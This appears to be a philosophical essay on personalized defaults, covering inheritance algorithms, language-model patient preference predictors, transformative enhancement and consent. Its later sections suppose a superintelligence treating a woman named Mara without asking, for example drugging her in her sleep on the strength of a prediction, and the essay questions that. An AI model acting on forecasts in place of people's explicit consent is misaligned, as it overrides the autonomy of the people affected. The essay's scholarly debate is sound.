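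Porat and Strahilevitz aren't very worried about people faking their behavior to change their defaults. They expect firms to keep most of their formulas secret, and faking a personality is expensive and hard to keep up. It's usually easier to ask for the term you want. In inheritance, that last point seems decisive for the property owner, because someone who cares enough to fake years of purchases can write a will instead.

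A son who stands to inherit more has an incentive to argue in court that his dead mother resembled the guinea pigs who favored their sons, and she can't contradict him. Porat and Strahilevitz expect a similar problem in contract disputes, where each side would claim to be the type of person who gets the better term. They hope that good data would settle such arguments.

Keeping defaults secret also has a drawback, because people need to know their default to decide whether they can do without a will. Porat and Strahilevitz say that many people could save that expense, since they would know that the law would roughly follow their wishes anyway. Porat and Strahilevitz would let people see their profiles and ask for changes, which is sensible, though it also makes the system easier to game.

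A rule that sends a mother's money to her children and a father's to his wife might strengthen the stereotype that mothers care more about their children. Porat and Strahilevitz reply that every default relies on statistics about groups, and that personalized ones just use better statistics. But they reject a default that changes women's names on marriage and not men's. They are more comfortable with a rule that combines many traits. For example, it could consider education as well as sex, since 20% of the Harvard alumnae in one study kept their surnames, compared with 10% of married women overall.

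Porat and Strahilevitz's opening example is a cruder kind of default, which sorts people by sex. American courts have disagreed about laws that do this. In 1981 an Arkansas court struck down an inheritance law that treated widows and widowers differently, while a Michigan court upheld one in 2007. An inheritance default is easier to defend than those laws because a will can override it. Leaving sex and race out of the algorithm entirely would make its predictions less accurate, and Porat and Strahilevitz suspect that most people would prefer the more accurate version.

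Privacy laws limit personalized defaults. Without records of what people buy and do online, defaults would have to rely on a few obvious traits, and Porat and Strahilevitz think that European rules could prevent personalized defaults from developing at all. They are probably right that many people will give up some privacy for a better deal. Inheritance complicates this, because the person who gave up the data is dead by the time anyone uses it, and the family are the people most likely to see it. A purchase history that helps a court divide an estate could also show a widow something her husband had hidden from her.

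### Inheritance and relationships

Shelly Kreiczer-Levy raises an objection specific to inheritance in *Big Data and the Modern Family* (2019), which David Horton reviewed for Jotwell. She finds the proposal attractive in some ways, because current law favors the nuclear family and a personalized rule could provide for a lover, a best friend, or a child whom the dead person raised but never adopted. But people usually decide who should inherit by thinking about their relationships. Someone's age, spending and social media posts may show what sort of person they were, but not which of their children they were close to or that they wanted a neighbor to have a particular vase.

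More computing power wouldn't solve this, because the evidence isn't in the record. Of two widows with identical purchases, one may have a son who visits every Sunday and the other a son who hasn't called in ten years. Kreiczer-Levy suggests looking at facts about the relationship, such as whether the dead person lived with a possible heir, supported them financially or relied on them for care. These facts should help, but they are ambiguous. A mother may support a son who can't manage money but want to leave her house to a daughter who can.

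Kreiczer-Levy also thinks that an accurate prediction could make a bad rule. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that most men of a certain description would leave nothing to their daughters. A court would then tell a daughter that her father had disinherited her, although he never had, and the law would make this kind of discrimination look normal. Horton's review calls this a "message of exclusion". A father who does want to disinherit his daughter can do so in a will.

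### Substituted judgment

A mistake about medical treatment can hurt the person being treated, unlike a mistake about a dead person's estate. S, a 26-year-old married woman, collapsed at home with a cardiac arrest. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no advance directive, which is a document stating what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

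*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens its proposal with the case of people who cannot answer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults could not decide for themselves when an important decision was due.

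Doctors and relatives should first follow whatever the patient said or wrote about the situation. If the patient left no such instructions, the usual standard is substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen if able. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that this standard combines a factual question about what the patient would decide with a moral claim that others should then do it. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the decision is based on what would be best for the patient.

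The person who judges what the patient would want is called a surrogate, and is usually a close relative. In a systematic review of studies that used hypothetical treatment scenarios, surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. In another study, they were right about whether the patient would take part in research only a little more than half the time. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, which fits the finding about research participation better than the findings about treatment. The role also causes many surrogates stress, guilt and lasting doubt.

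### From group statistics to personal records

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. They would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical medical situations and record facts such as each person's age, sex, religion and education. A statistical model could then use the same facts about a patient who cannot answer to estimate what that patient would want. For a young woman being tube-fed, for instance, it might show that most young women with her background wouldn't want the feeding to continue.

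They described three ways to use the estimate. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and family. It could also be a "weak default", which applies unless a surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The last two are unusual personalized defaults because only someone other than the patient can opt out. If surrogates misjudge the patient in a third of cases, their objections will sometimes correct the model's errors and sometimes override accurate predictions.

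Critics such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin objected that such a prediction wouldn't respect S even if it were correct. People don't refuse a feeding tube because they are 26, or because of their type of insurance. In a strong version of this view, anyone deciding for S should use only the reasons, values and evidence she would have used herself.

Earp and colleagues designed their version partly to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further, on text by or about one patient. This text could include emails, blog posts, medical records, social media activity and answers to questionnaires about treatment. They also suggest games in which people trade one value off against another, to bring out preferences they might not be able to state. The model can be trained more times on material that matters more.

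The result would be a kind of digital twin for medical decisions. It would predict whether S would want the feeding tube, how much say she would want her family to have, and how certain she would be about these preferences. She might not want her family to have much say. In one survey, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after hearing that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

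Using personal data only partly meets the critics' objection, because whether a prediction reflects S's reasons depends on which of her data it relies on. An email in which she explains why she would hate to live on a feeding tube contains her reasons. Her browsing history, although specific to her, is no more a reason to refuse the tube than her age is. Earp and colleagues would use purchases and browsing as well as emails.

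They also question whether anyone needs to know the patient's reasons. Suppose a relative remembers S saying that she would refuse a feeding tube, but doesn't know why. Most people would think that following her wish respects her. That seems right, but the relative is passing on something S said. It doesn't follow that acting on an inference from her shopping would respect her equally well.

Another objection is that patients may care how others work out their wishes. Someone might not mind a prediction based on their medical records but hate one based on old Facebook posts. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude any source or refuse the predictor altogether. That works for people who make their wishes known in time. For someone like S, who did not, they list four options without choosing between them: ask her family for consent, use only public information, go ahead without consent,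 or don't use the predictor.

### How accurate are the predictors?

Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first working prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (NEJM AI, 2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large survey of health and aging. The prototype reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, which they judged to be as good as or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. Two of the team, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticized the personalized predictor in an article, calling such systems "preference parrots".

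This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model can learn someone's medical wishes from their emails, because the prototype learned from survey data. If surrogates are right about two-thirds of the time, the improvement over them is only a few percentage points. As with the other accuracy scores, how impressive 70.6% is also depends on how often always guessing the most common answer would have been right.

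Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite the prototype in a long reply to their critics. They also cite encouraging results from digital twins built from two-hour interviews, and suggest that a similar interview about medical values could do as well for treatment decisions. It might, but the interviews in the study by Su and colleagues barely helped with dilemmas, and whether to continue S's feeding is much more like a dilemma than a survey question about political attitudes. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describe a similar limitation of language models, which can predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy but may not capture how individuals differ.

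People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a systematic review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A predictor with a perfect record of what S wanted at 24 could still be wrong about what she wanted at 26.

A deeper problem is that accuracy is hard to measure, because nobody can ask the patient what she wants. She may die without ever being able to answer, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her wishes. Earp and colleagues accept that certainty is impossible, whether a person or a model makes the prediction. They would test predictors on healthy people who answer hypothetical questions and, where possible, on patients who are about to lose the ability to decide.

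But those tests don't quite measure what Earp and colleagues say they want to predict. In their reply, they agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that the goal should be to predict the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what the patient would have chosen. They give the example of a patient who would have refused intravenous drugs out of a terror of needles. They think doctors shouldn't withhold those drugs now that the patient is unconscious.

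That conclusion is humane, but a model that matches people's stated answers well will also learn the fear of needles. If its designers correct for such fears, it will match the answers less often, and they will need another way to show that its predictions reflect the patient's values rather than the designers'. Any idealized target has this problem, and it is worse when the patient can't object.

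### "Either unhelpful or unnecessary"

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, May 2026) argues that personalized predictors (P4s) are unnecessary when a patient's records show what they wanted, because the family can read the records. When the records don't show this, the paper argues, the model has no personal evidence to use, so it relies on patterns in its general training data and becomes a group predictor again.

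Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralyzed for life if life support saved her. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and thoughtful exchange of messages, Alice had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralyzed. At best, the predictor would repeat this without showing when she said it, to whom, or whether she was serious. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the model would still produce an equally confident-sounding answer, and her family could not distinguish it from one based on her messages.

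Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. In one example, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she has often expressed this view in her messages. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend while telling her family what they expect to hear. A model trained on all her messages will tend to repeat the older view because far more of them express it. Giving private messages more weight wouldn't help, because both views appear in them.

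Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, the Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor would ask it whether Alice would want life support, and it would return Alice's own words for and against, each with its date and a link to the original. The family and doctors would weigh these passages. Marchegiani concedes that the tool exposes more private information than a prediction does, including secrets of the people Alice wrote to. It can also leave a family with contradictory quotations and no answer, though she considers this honest when the evidence conflicts.

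The dilemma works well for Alice's message to her friend and for the empty record, but less well for cases in between, where no single item settles the question but several together make one answer more likely. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, a few of a person's past answers made the predictions much better, though none of them answered the request in question. Someone or something had to draw an inference from those answers, beyond retrieving and reading them.

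Marchegiani's tool draws inferences too. In her sample results for Alice, the evidence for continuing treatment includes a line from an email to a new colleague, "My faith is a big part of who I am". The evidence against includes Alice's registration as an organ donor, though many donors would want doctors to try everything first. The tool has already interpreted both items by sorting them this way, and the family must then interpret them again. These are often the same relatives who misjudge a third of hypothetical scenarios. Quotations can also mislead careful readers, as people's own words did in the audit by Su and colleagues.

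Her complaint about hidden evidence is harder to answer, because a family can't check what a fine-tuned model has learned from ten years of email. If they are shown a quotation, they can check it, and can remember that Alice was only humoring her grandmother when she wrote it.

Earp and colleagues published their reply to earlier critics in April 2026, a month before Marchegiani's article, but it addresses a worry close to hers. Starke and Jox had warned that a fine-tuned model might revert to the views most common in its general training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as an engineering problem, since designers can adjust how strongly the personal data influence the model, and they want to build one to find out whether this works. But no adjustment can solve the problem if the personal data contain nothing relevant.

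The reply also describes a predictor that gives reasons. For example, it might predict that a patient named John wouldn't want to be kept alive, and cite an email from a certain date in 1990 in which he told a friend that he would never want to live like the friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. The family could look up the email and decide how much it matters. The email is real evidence even if the model reached its prediction some other way.

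The rival proposals are now similar enough that one system could combine them. It could find and show the relevant passages, then separately estimate what the patient would want and how much of that estimate comes from data about similar people. For someone like Alice, who has no relevant messages, it would report that it had found nothing and was relying on group statistics. Her family might still want to know what most people in her position choose, but they shouldn't mistake that for something Alice said.

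### Why a directive counts for more

Several critics would rather spend the money on getting people to write advance directives. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons to prefer a directive to a prediction. First, it is better evidence, because the patient has thought about the question and answered it. Second, a person who signs a directive is making a decision, much as someone who signs a will decides who gets the house. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary".

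So a prediction could match, word for word, the directive a person would have written and still lack something the directive has. If that's right, better accuracy would make the predictor more useful but never equivalent to a directive.

Earp and colleagues agree that a recent directive covering the exact situation would be ideal. But after decades of campaigns for directives, most people still don't have one, and a 2021 review that they cite found no evidence that this kind of planning made patients more likely to get care that matched their goals. Funer and Hempeler hope that digital tools will make planning easier, and the predictor might help by drafting a directive for the patient to approve. S can no longer write or approve a directive, so the relevant comparison is between a model and her divided family.

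### When the person can answer

That comparison makes even a fairly inaccurate predictor worth considering. A predictor that is right 70% of the time is useful when the alternative is a distressed relative who is right 67% of the time. The comparison doesn't apply to competent adults, because doctors can ask them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a capable patient's refusal ordinarily stands even if everyone else thinks it unwise, and that treating the patient anyway could amount to assault. Substituted judgment begins only when the patient has lost the ability to decide.

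It also doesn't apply to some people who lack that ability. Young children have never been able to make such decisions, so they have no former autonomy for a surrogate to respect, and adults decide according to the child's interests. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, who was 12 when she refused a heart transplant and insisted that she wouldn't change her mind. The real girl behind the case later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad. She could still change her answer, unlike S or someone who has died without a will.

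Some patients are only temporarily unable to answer, for example because of delirium. If the decision can wait until they recover, there is little reason to predict what they would choose. But often the decision can't wait: S's doctors must either continue the tube feeding or stop it, and a dead person's house must go to somebody. Someone has to act without the person's answer, so even an uncertain guess at the person's wishes is better than ignoring those wishes.

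Mara's situation has neither of these features, though her unopened notice and S's silence might look much alike in a database, where both would appear as missing replies. Mara can open the notice tomorrow, or the superintelligence can ask her in a way she won't overlook. If she takes a month to answer, her brain stays as it is in the meantime.

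## Predicting a choice that would change the chooser

Waiting for Mara's answer makes sense if she can work out what she wants. A week of reading would probably be enough for her to decide about pills that improve her memory a little and that she can stop taking. But the superintelligence might offer to make her far more intelligent than any human has ever been. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) calls this radical enhancement, a term he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Agar opposes radical enhancement but accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range.

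Mara's record is a poor guide to the radical offer. The models that predicted people's choices well had data on earlier choices of the same kind, and she has made none. Her record also shows only what she values when she decides, and the enhancement might change those values before she lives with the result.

### What she can't find out beforehand

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, a summary of her 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. This person has talked to Dracula's minions, who love their new lives. A friend who is already a vampire admits that drinking blood seemed gross at first, but says only vampires can understand why it's worth it.

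Paul calls becoming a vampire a transformative experience. Such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes their core preferences or their idea of who they are. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* suggests that a first taste of Vegemite probably only teaches people what Vegemite is like.

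Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Parents can describe it, and researchers can report how many find it joyful or exhausting. Paul thinks neither tells a childless woman what it would be like for her, just as no description tells someone who has never seen color what a blue sky looks like. She also doesn't know what sort of person she will be afterward. So she can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each life and picking the one she prefers.

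Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They argue that:

- a choice is rational by a person's own values only if the person has enough relevant information;
- nobody can have enough information about a transformative experience before going through it;
- some enhancements are transformative.

So nobody can rationally choose those enhancements to get more of what they value. Lyreskog and McKeown compare the chooser to a game show contestant who wants the box with more money but knows only that one box is orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny.

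Lyreskog and McKeown have to support the third premise by analogy, since no human has ever had an IQ of 500. They quote a person diagnosed with psychopathy, who said they feel emotions at between zero and two out of ten when most people feel them at seven or eight. Someone with no conscience would probably find that gaining one changed everything, and a large enough increase in ordinary empathy might be just as hard to imagine in advance. This is plausible for radical changes, but Lyreskog and McKeown don't claim it about most enhancements. Mara's memory pills may be more like learning to swim, which is new to every beginner but rarely changes who they are.

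The second premise is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reply to Paul by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), who imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can say what it's like. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that people who look for this reason are choosing based on the value others have assigned to the experience, not on what it is like. That is true, but it is also true of many sensible choices. The mystery box fits Mara's case less well because looking into it doesn't change what people enjoy.

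### Would she say yes, and would she be right?

A superintelligence could still predict Mara's answer, because a choice can be predictable even when the person making it doesn't fully understand it. A demographer can estimate how many couples will have a first child next year, although none of those couples knows what parenthood will be like. If Mara refuses anything that involves her brain, a forecast that she will say no will be right whether or not she has a good reason.

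Mara's answer may depend on how the superintelligence asks, though. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) describe an experiment in which people who first considered whether they would pay $10 to attend a professor's poetry reading found attending more attractive than people who first considered whether they would attend if they were paid $10. They seem to have formed their preferences on the spot, and Mara might do the same.

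Predicting whether saying yes would be right by her own values is a different task, because it's unclear which values count as her own when they are about to change. She might care most about her old friends now, but after the enhancement care most about mathematics that none of them could follow. Her enhanced life could then be a loss by her present values and a gain by her later ones, and forecasting both sets of values more accurately wouldn't show which to use.

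### Glad either way

Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". The judgment that counts is the one people make afterward. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that this test sometimes gives no single answer. His example is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. Thomas has the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but not if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He approves of the result either way.

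Sunstein says the test still rules out anything Thomas would dislike afterward. But it gives no way to choose between two outcomes he would approve of. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem in transformative decisions, where people might be happy with either choice.

Mara may be in this position. If she were enhanced, she would look back on her old life as cramped and be glad she had left it. If she refused, she would be glad she had kept her own mind. A superintelligence that chooses for her because it expects her to be glad of the result will turn out to be right whether it enhances her or leaves her alone.

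When people keep a default out of inertia, a choice architect can discover the mistake by asking some of them to choose for themselves. But when an option changes people so that they come to approve of it, asking whether they are happy with it reveals no mistake. Giving a few people the opposite of their predicted option doesn't help either, because if everyone comes to approve of what they got, both groups' approval rates are 100%. In the acceptance formula, the stay share is then 1, and *p* + (1 − *p*) × 1 equals 1 for every value of *p*, so acceptance is the same whether the predictions are right about everyone or no one.

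Approval that comes from a change of values isn't always suspect. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who used to talk on his phone while driving, saw vivid warnings, and now can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings gave him a reason to change his mind. But Sunstein also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman in which later approval is clearly a bad guide. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have given her a different child, but that later gladness is no reason to conceive now.

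One could require that a person approve of the change both before and after it. Mara refuses now, so enhancing her would fail this test. But Pettigrew shows that even people who approve at both times can end up worse off. Someone might value being a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. Becoming a parent would lower these values to 12 and 8. He would prefer parenthood both before and after, yet he would have been much better off staying childless, at 120 and with a slight regret. Something like this may happen to people who get what they longed for. Lyreskog and McKeown quote Buzz Aldrin, who found after walking on the Moon that there was "no project worth pouring myself into".

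### Weighing Mara against her later self

Pettigrew's own solution is for people to decide on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as the head of an activist group decides for members who want different things. They give each self a weight and take the weighted average of how much the selves value a life. Pettigrew's example is someone who prefers to stay childless but would love being a parent, and his numbers fit Mara's case equally well.

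| Whose values | Value of staying as she is | Value of being enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Mara now | 12 | 8 |
| Mara if she refuses | 12 | 8 |
| Mara if enhanced | 4 | 128 |

If Mara gives her present self three times as much weight as her enhanced self, accepting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Refusing is worth 12, because her values wouldn't change. So she should accept, even though she now prefers to refuse. With these numbers, she should accept as long as her enhanced self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight.

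That conclusion depends heavily on the 128. If we divide both of the enhanced Mara's numbers by ten, to 0.4 and 12.8, they still describe the same preferences, including the risks she would take to keep her new life. But being enhanced is now worth 9.2, and Mara should refuse. The method therefore needs a common scale for the two Maras' values. Pettigrew has proposed one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, whether any such comparison can succeed is an open question. Paul also objects that the method treats Mara's future self as somebody else.

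Setting the weights is also a problem. Pettigrew thinks people owe their other selves at least some weight, unless those selves have abhorrent values, but may give less to selves they hardly recognize. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and who tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Mara might feel the same about her enhanced self.

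A superintelligence could look for Mara's weights in what she says and in her past choices, such as how much she saves for retirement. But Pettigrew points out that many people haven't settled how much their future selves should count. If Mara hasn't, her record doesn't contain those weights.

### Asking people who have done it

If other people had already had the enhancement, Mara could ask them about it. Like Paul's vampires, they might all be delighted, but the enhancement may have changed what delights them. People who refused might be just as pleased. She would learn more from bad reports. If most enhanced people regretted it even by their new values, she would have a strong reason to refuse.

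Mara may also differ from the people she asks. The philosopher Sarah Moss raised this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with childbirth. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't treat 50% as her own chance. Unlike Mara, the first people to accept a radical enhancement will presumably have longed for it. A superintelligence could adjust for this once it had data on enough people like her, but the first of them would have to choose without that data. Blackford notes that radical enhancement has no role models yet, whereas people who want to become doctors or parents can watch others do it.

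Even plenty of testimony might not make the experience familiar. Lyreskog and McKeown point out that seeing the Earth from space still affects astronauts profoundly, even though earlier astronauts have described it many times. Testimony is more useful for practical matters, like whether enhanced people get headaches or can still enjoy talking to their families.

### Trying it first

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested approaching big decisions through reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. Blackford similarly thinks that radical enhancement should come through moderate enhancement, with pauses to reassess. Mara would learn things from a month's trial that she can't learn from descriptions.

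But if the enhanced Mara decides what happens at the end of the month, she will use her enhanced values, and the trial may be permanent in practice. Mara could instead tell the superintelligence beforehand to restore her, whatever she says at the time. The restored Mara could then compare the two lives, though she might remember only that she once understood things she no longer understands.

The enhanced Mara might also beg to stay as she is. Lyreskog and McKeown describe a similar problem with dementia, which Walsh (2020) considers transformative. On this view, a directive written before the illness should count for little, because its author couldn't know what life with dementia would be like. If so, Mara's instruction may not bind her enhanced self either.

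A trial gives a clear result if Mara wants the same thing at the end of the month and after her restoration. Smaller steps make this more likely, since each one changes her values less. But ten small steps, each acceptable to the Mara who takes it, could still lead to a life that the original Mara would have rejected. That isn't always bad. Two people have coffee, then dinner, and decades later have a life together that neither could have imagined at the start. But they had seen other couples, so they had some idea of where dating might lead.

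### Present values and the wish to find out

Blackford finds it plausible that people can only act on the values they have now. This explains why Deborah should wait, and it means Mara can decide by her present values, provided they cover the offer. Acting on those values needn't keep her as she is forever, because they can include openness to change. Children, for example, want to grow up even if they sense that adults care about different things.

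Lyreskog and McKeown suggest in a footnote that refusing may be rational even when accepting isn't, since Mara knows her present life and can choose to continue it. They acknowledge the possible objection that she can't rationally choose between two lives when she knows only one. Paul likewise says that people who turn down a new experience don't know what they will miss. Present values can also lead people into lives they will hate, as with Pettigrew's unhappy parent. People who act on their present values still need a forecast of how their later selves will fare, which most presumably care about already.

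Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. Mara would ask herself whether she wants to find out what an enhanced life is like and who she would become. She can answer this without knowing what she will find. Lyreskog and McKeown agree that such a choice can be rational, and compare it to taking psychedelics for the experience. They add that advocates of enhancement rarely give this reason.

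The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that a wish for discovery gives no way to value one discovery above another, so Mara can't use it to choose between being enhanced and, say, emigrating. Such a wish is also a reason only for people who have it. Mara buys every new device, but a new phone leaves her the same person, and she can return it. She has said she would never alter her brain, which suggests she doesn't want this particular discovery.

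### Simulating both lives

McCoy and Ullman imagine a machine that chooses whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Following Paul, they accept that it couldn't adequately simulate itself past a change in its central preferences. A superintelligence that simulates Mara may not have this limitation, since its own preferences stay the same and it may already understand minds far more complex than hers. Suppose it can simulate the next fifty years of her life without mistakes, both with and without the enhancement.

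That would settle many cases. If the enhanced Mara would be miserable and wish she had refused, present and future Mara would agree that she should refuse. People like Pettigrew's unhappy parent would also get a warning from the simulations. If Mara is refusing only because she expects to lose her friends, learning that she would keep them might change her mind.

If Mara would be glad either way, Sunstein suggests asking directly which outcome is better for her welfare, or looking at what informed people choose when they have to choose for themselves. Paul and Sunstein think that welfare might settle some transformative choices too, despite serious doubts about whether different goods can be measured on one scale. A simulation could compare pain, health and loneliness in the two lives. If the enhanced life were better in every respect, that would be a strong argument for it. But if it had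 more understanding and less intimacy, the superintelligence would need to know how much intimacy the added understanding was worth, and the answer would depend on whether it used Mara's present or later values. Other informed people's choices wouldn't resolve this, because those people would be choosing with their own unenhanced values.

The superintelligence also could not simply pass on what it had learned. It might know exactly what an enhanced life is like, but it would have to either describe that life in terms Mara can understand now or let her experience it, which would amount to a trial.

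There may also be no right answer until Mara chooses. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, committing to one option can itself give the person a reason for it. If this controversial view is correct, a simulation could predict which option Mara would commit to, but her reason for that option would come from committing to it.

Imagine that the superintelligence tells Mara everything it can. If she accepts, she will make discoveries that nobody else alive can follow and drift away from two of her three closest friends. If she refuses, she will keep all three friends but never understand what she missed. Either way, she will be glad of her choice. She would know more about her future than any prospective parent ever has, but she would still have to decide how much the enhanced Mara's gladness should count.

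## Whether an accurate prediction can stand in for a decision

The difficulties so far have been that predictions might be wrong and that offers might change what Mara values. Suppose neither problem exists. The enhancement improves her memory a little, doesn't change what she cares about, and wears off within a day if she asks the superintelligence to stop. This case ignores, for now, her old remark that she would never alter her brain. The superintelligence knows for certain that she would say yes if she had the facts and a week to think.

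Suppose the superintelligence can give Mara the drug while she sleeps. Sending her pills would be a poor test, because swallowing one would already be a decision. It can ask her first and wait a week for her answer, or it can notify her that the treatment starts on Monday unless she objects. She ends up with the same memory either way. Apart from the cost of the data, the only differences left to weigh are the effort of answering and *v*, the value of choosing for oneself. If the second plan still wrongs Mara, it isn't because she gets something she would have refused.

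### The case for not asking

People can be predictable and still free. Anyone who knows an honest woman well can predict that she will hand in a lost wallet, but she is no less free, because the prediction is reliable only because of her character. Boethius argued similarly in the sixth century that God's foreknowledge doesn't force people to act, just as watching a man walk doesn't make him walk.

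Acting on a prediction can also be considerate. A husband who knows what his wife likes and orders for her while she parks the car after a long shift may show her more respect than one who hands her the menu. Sunstein notes that such predictions can also account for the kind of variety a person has enjoyed.

In *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein (2016) replies to MacKay and Robinson, who think that presuming consent to organ donation intrudes on autonomy because it bypasses people's reasoning. He defends defaults in general, answering that people have freedom of speech without registering for it and that a printer's preset settings don't reduce anyone's autonomy. Oregon and California now register eligible voters automatically, and he thinks other states should too. He also argues that requiring people to answer takes up their limited attention, a "bandwidth tax" that itself intrudes on autonomy.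 In *Choosing Not to Choose*, he argues that forcing people to make a choice they would rather not make can be paternalistic.

If Sunstein is right, a superintelligence that asked Mara about everything she was certain to approve would leave her less able to run her own life, because answering would take up her attention. That argument works well for printer settings but less well for decisions about her brain, because the reason to save attention on printer settings is to have some left for decisions like these.

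The restaurant example also depends on more than accuracy. The wife has let her husband order before, she can send the fish back, and she probably orders for him sometimes. If a stranger at the next table had read a file on her and ordered her the right fish, she would be alarmed. The stranger's prediction is as good as the husband's, so something else must make the husband's act respectful, most likely the permission she has given him over the years.

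### Predicting a decision and acting on the prediction

The argument about the wallet does not cover the case where the superintelligence treats Mara without asking. The honest woman does hand in the wallet, so the predicted free act takes place. Mara never says yes, so the prediction only describes what she would have said if asked. Predicting her answer does not make her less free, but treating her without asking takes away a chance to use that freedom.

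So someone can consistently think that perfect prediction is harmless and still object to this use of it. A wife who knows her husband will order the trout, and lets him order it, knows just as much as one who orders it for him. The superintelligence could likewise use its forecast to have the drug ready and then ask the person whether they want it.

Its defenders can reply that Mara still has the last word, because the notice lets her object. Silence is sometimes a way of agreeing, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. But the people in the room heard the question and could easily have spoken up, and the chair could see that they were paying attention. Mara leaves most official notices unopened, so her silence may mean only that she never read this one.

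An ordinary company could say it assumed she had read the letter, but a superintelligence that predicts perfectly can't use that excuse, because it knows whether she will open it. If she will open it and then choose to do nothing, her silence is close to real consent. If she won't open it, the superintelligence is relying entirely on its forecast, and her right to opt out is only formal.

### Losses that require explicit consent

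Sunstein thinks defaults go wrong when they invade or take certain rights or interests without explicit consent, even if they save people trouble. Other defaults, in his view, need not trouble anyone. He imagines the American tax authority giving 1% of everyone's after-tax income to the United Way, a large charity, unless they opt out or name another charity. Strong majorities in the United States and several European nations disapprove of donations by default. Sunstein suggests that people may think charity has to be active to be charity, and that they seem to believe nobody should lose money without explicitly agreeing to it. He thinks presumed consent to organ donation is objectionable for a similar reason, if it is objectionable at all.

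Suppose the prediction in his example were perfect, so that the tax authority took the 1% only from people who would have agreed if asked. Nobody would lose money they would have kept, which should satisfy anyone worried about unwilling donors. But if charity has to be active, these people still wouldn't have given anything, and they wouldn't have explicitly consented either. Sunstein requires people to have expressed their will, and a more accurate prediction can't meet that requirement.

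It's less clear whether the requirement covers Mara. Sunstein's examples are mostly about people who lose something for the benefit of others, and he supports enrolling poor children for free school meals without an application from their parents. A better memory is also a benefit, but a child can leave an unwanted lunch uneaten, whereas the drug is already in Mara's brain when she wakes up. Sunstein admits that the contexts requiring an active choice still need to be specified. Choices about what enters one's brain seem at least as good a candidate as choices about 1% of one's income.

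If it does count, a default of treating Mara would require her explicit consent, while a default of not treating her would require nothing from her, even if she would have preferred the treatment.

### Scanlon's reasons for wanting to choose

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks why people want outcomes to depend on their choices. Sometimes the reason is instrumental, as when a diner orders from the menu because she is then more likely to get a meal she enjoys. But in an unfamiliar restaurant, a friend who knows the food may choose better for her. If a system could predict perfectly which meal she would enjoy, choosing for herself would have no instrumental value.

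Scanlon calls another value of choice "representative." An anniversary present means something partly because the husband chose it, and his wife may prefer his choice to a better one by a professional shopper. A shop with a perfect model of him would send the same scarf he would have picked, so it would represent his taste equally well. But his wife would probably be disappointed to learn that the shop had mailed it before he had thought about the anniversary, because the scarf would no longer show that he had spent time looking for it.

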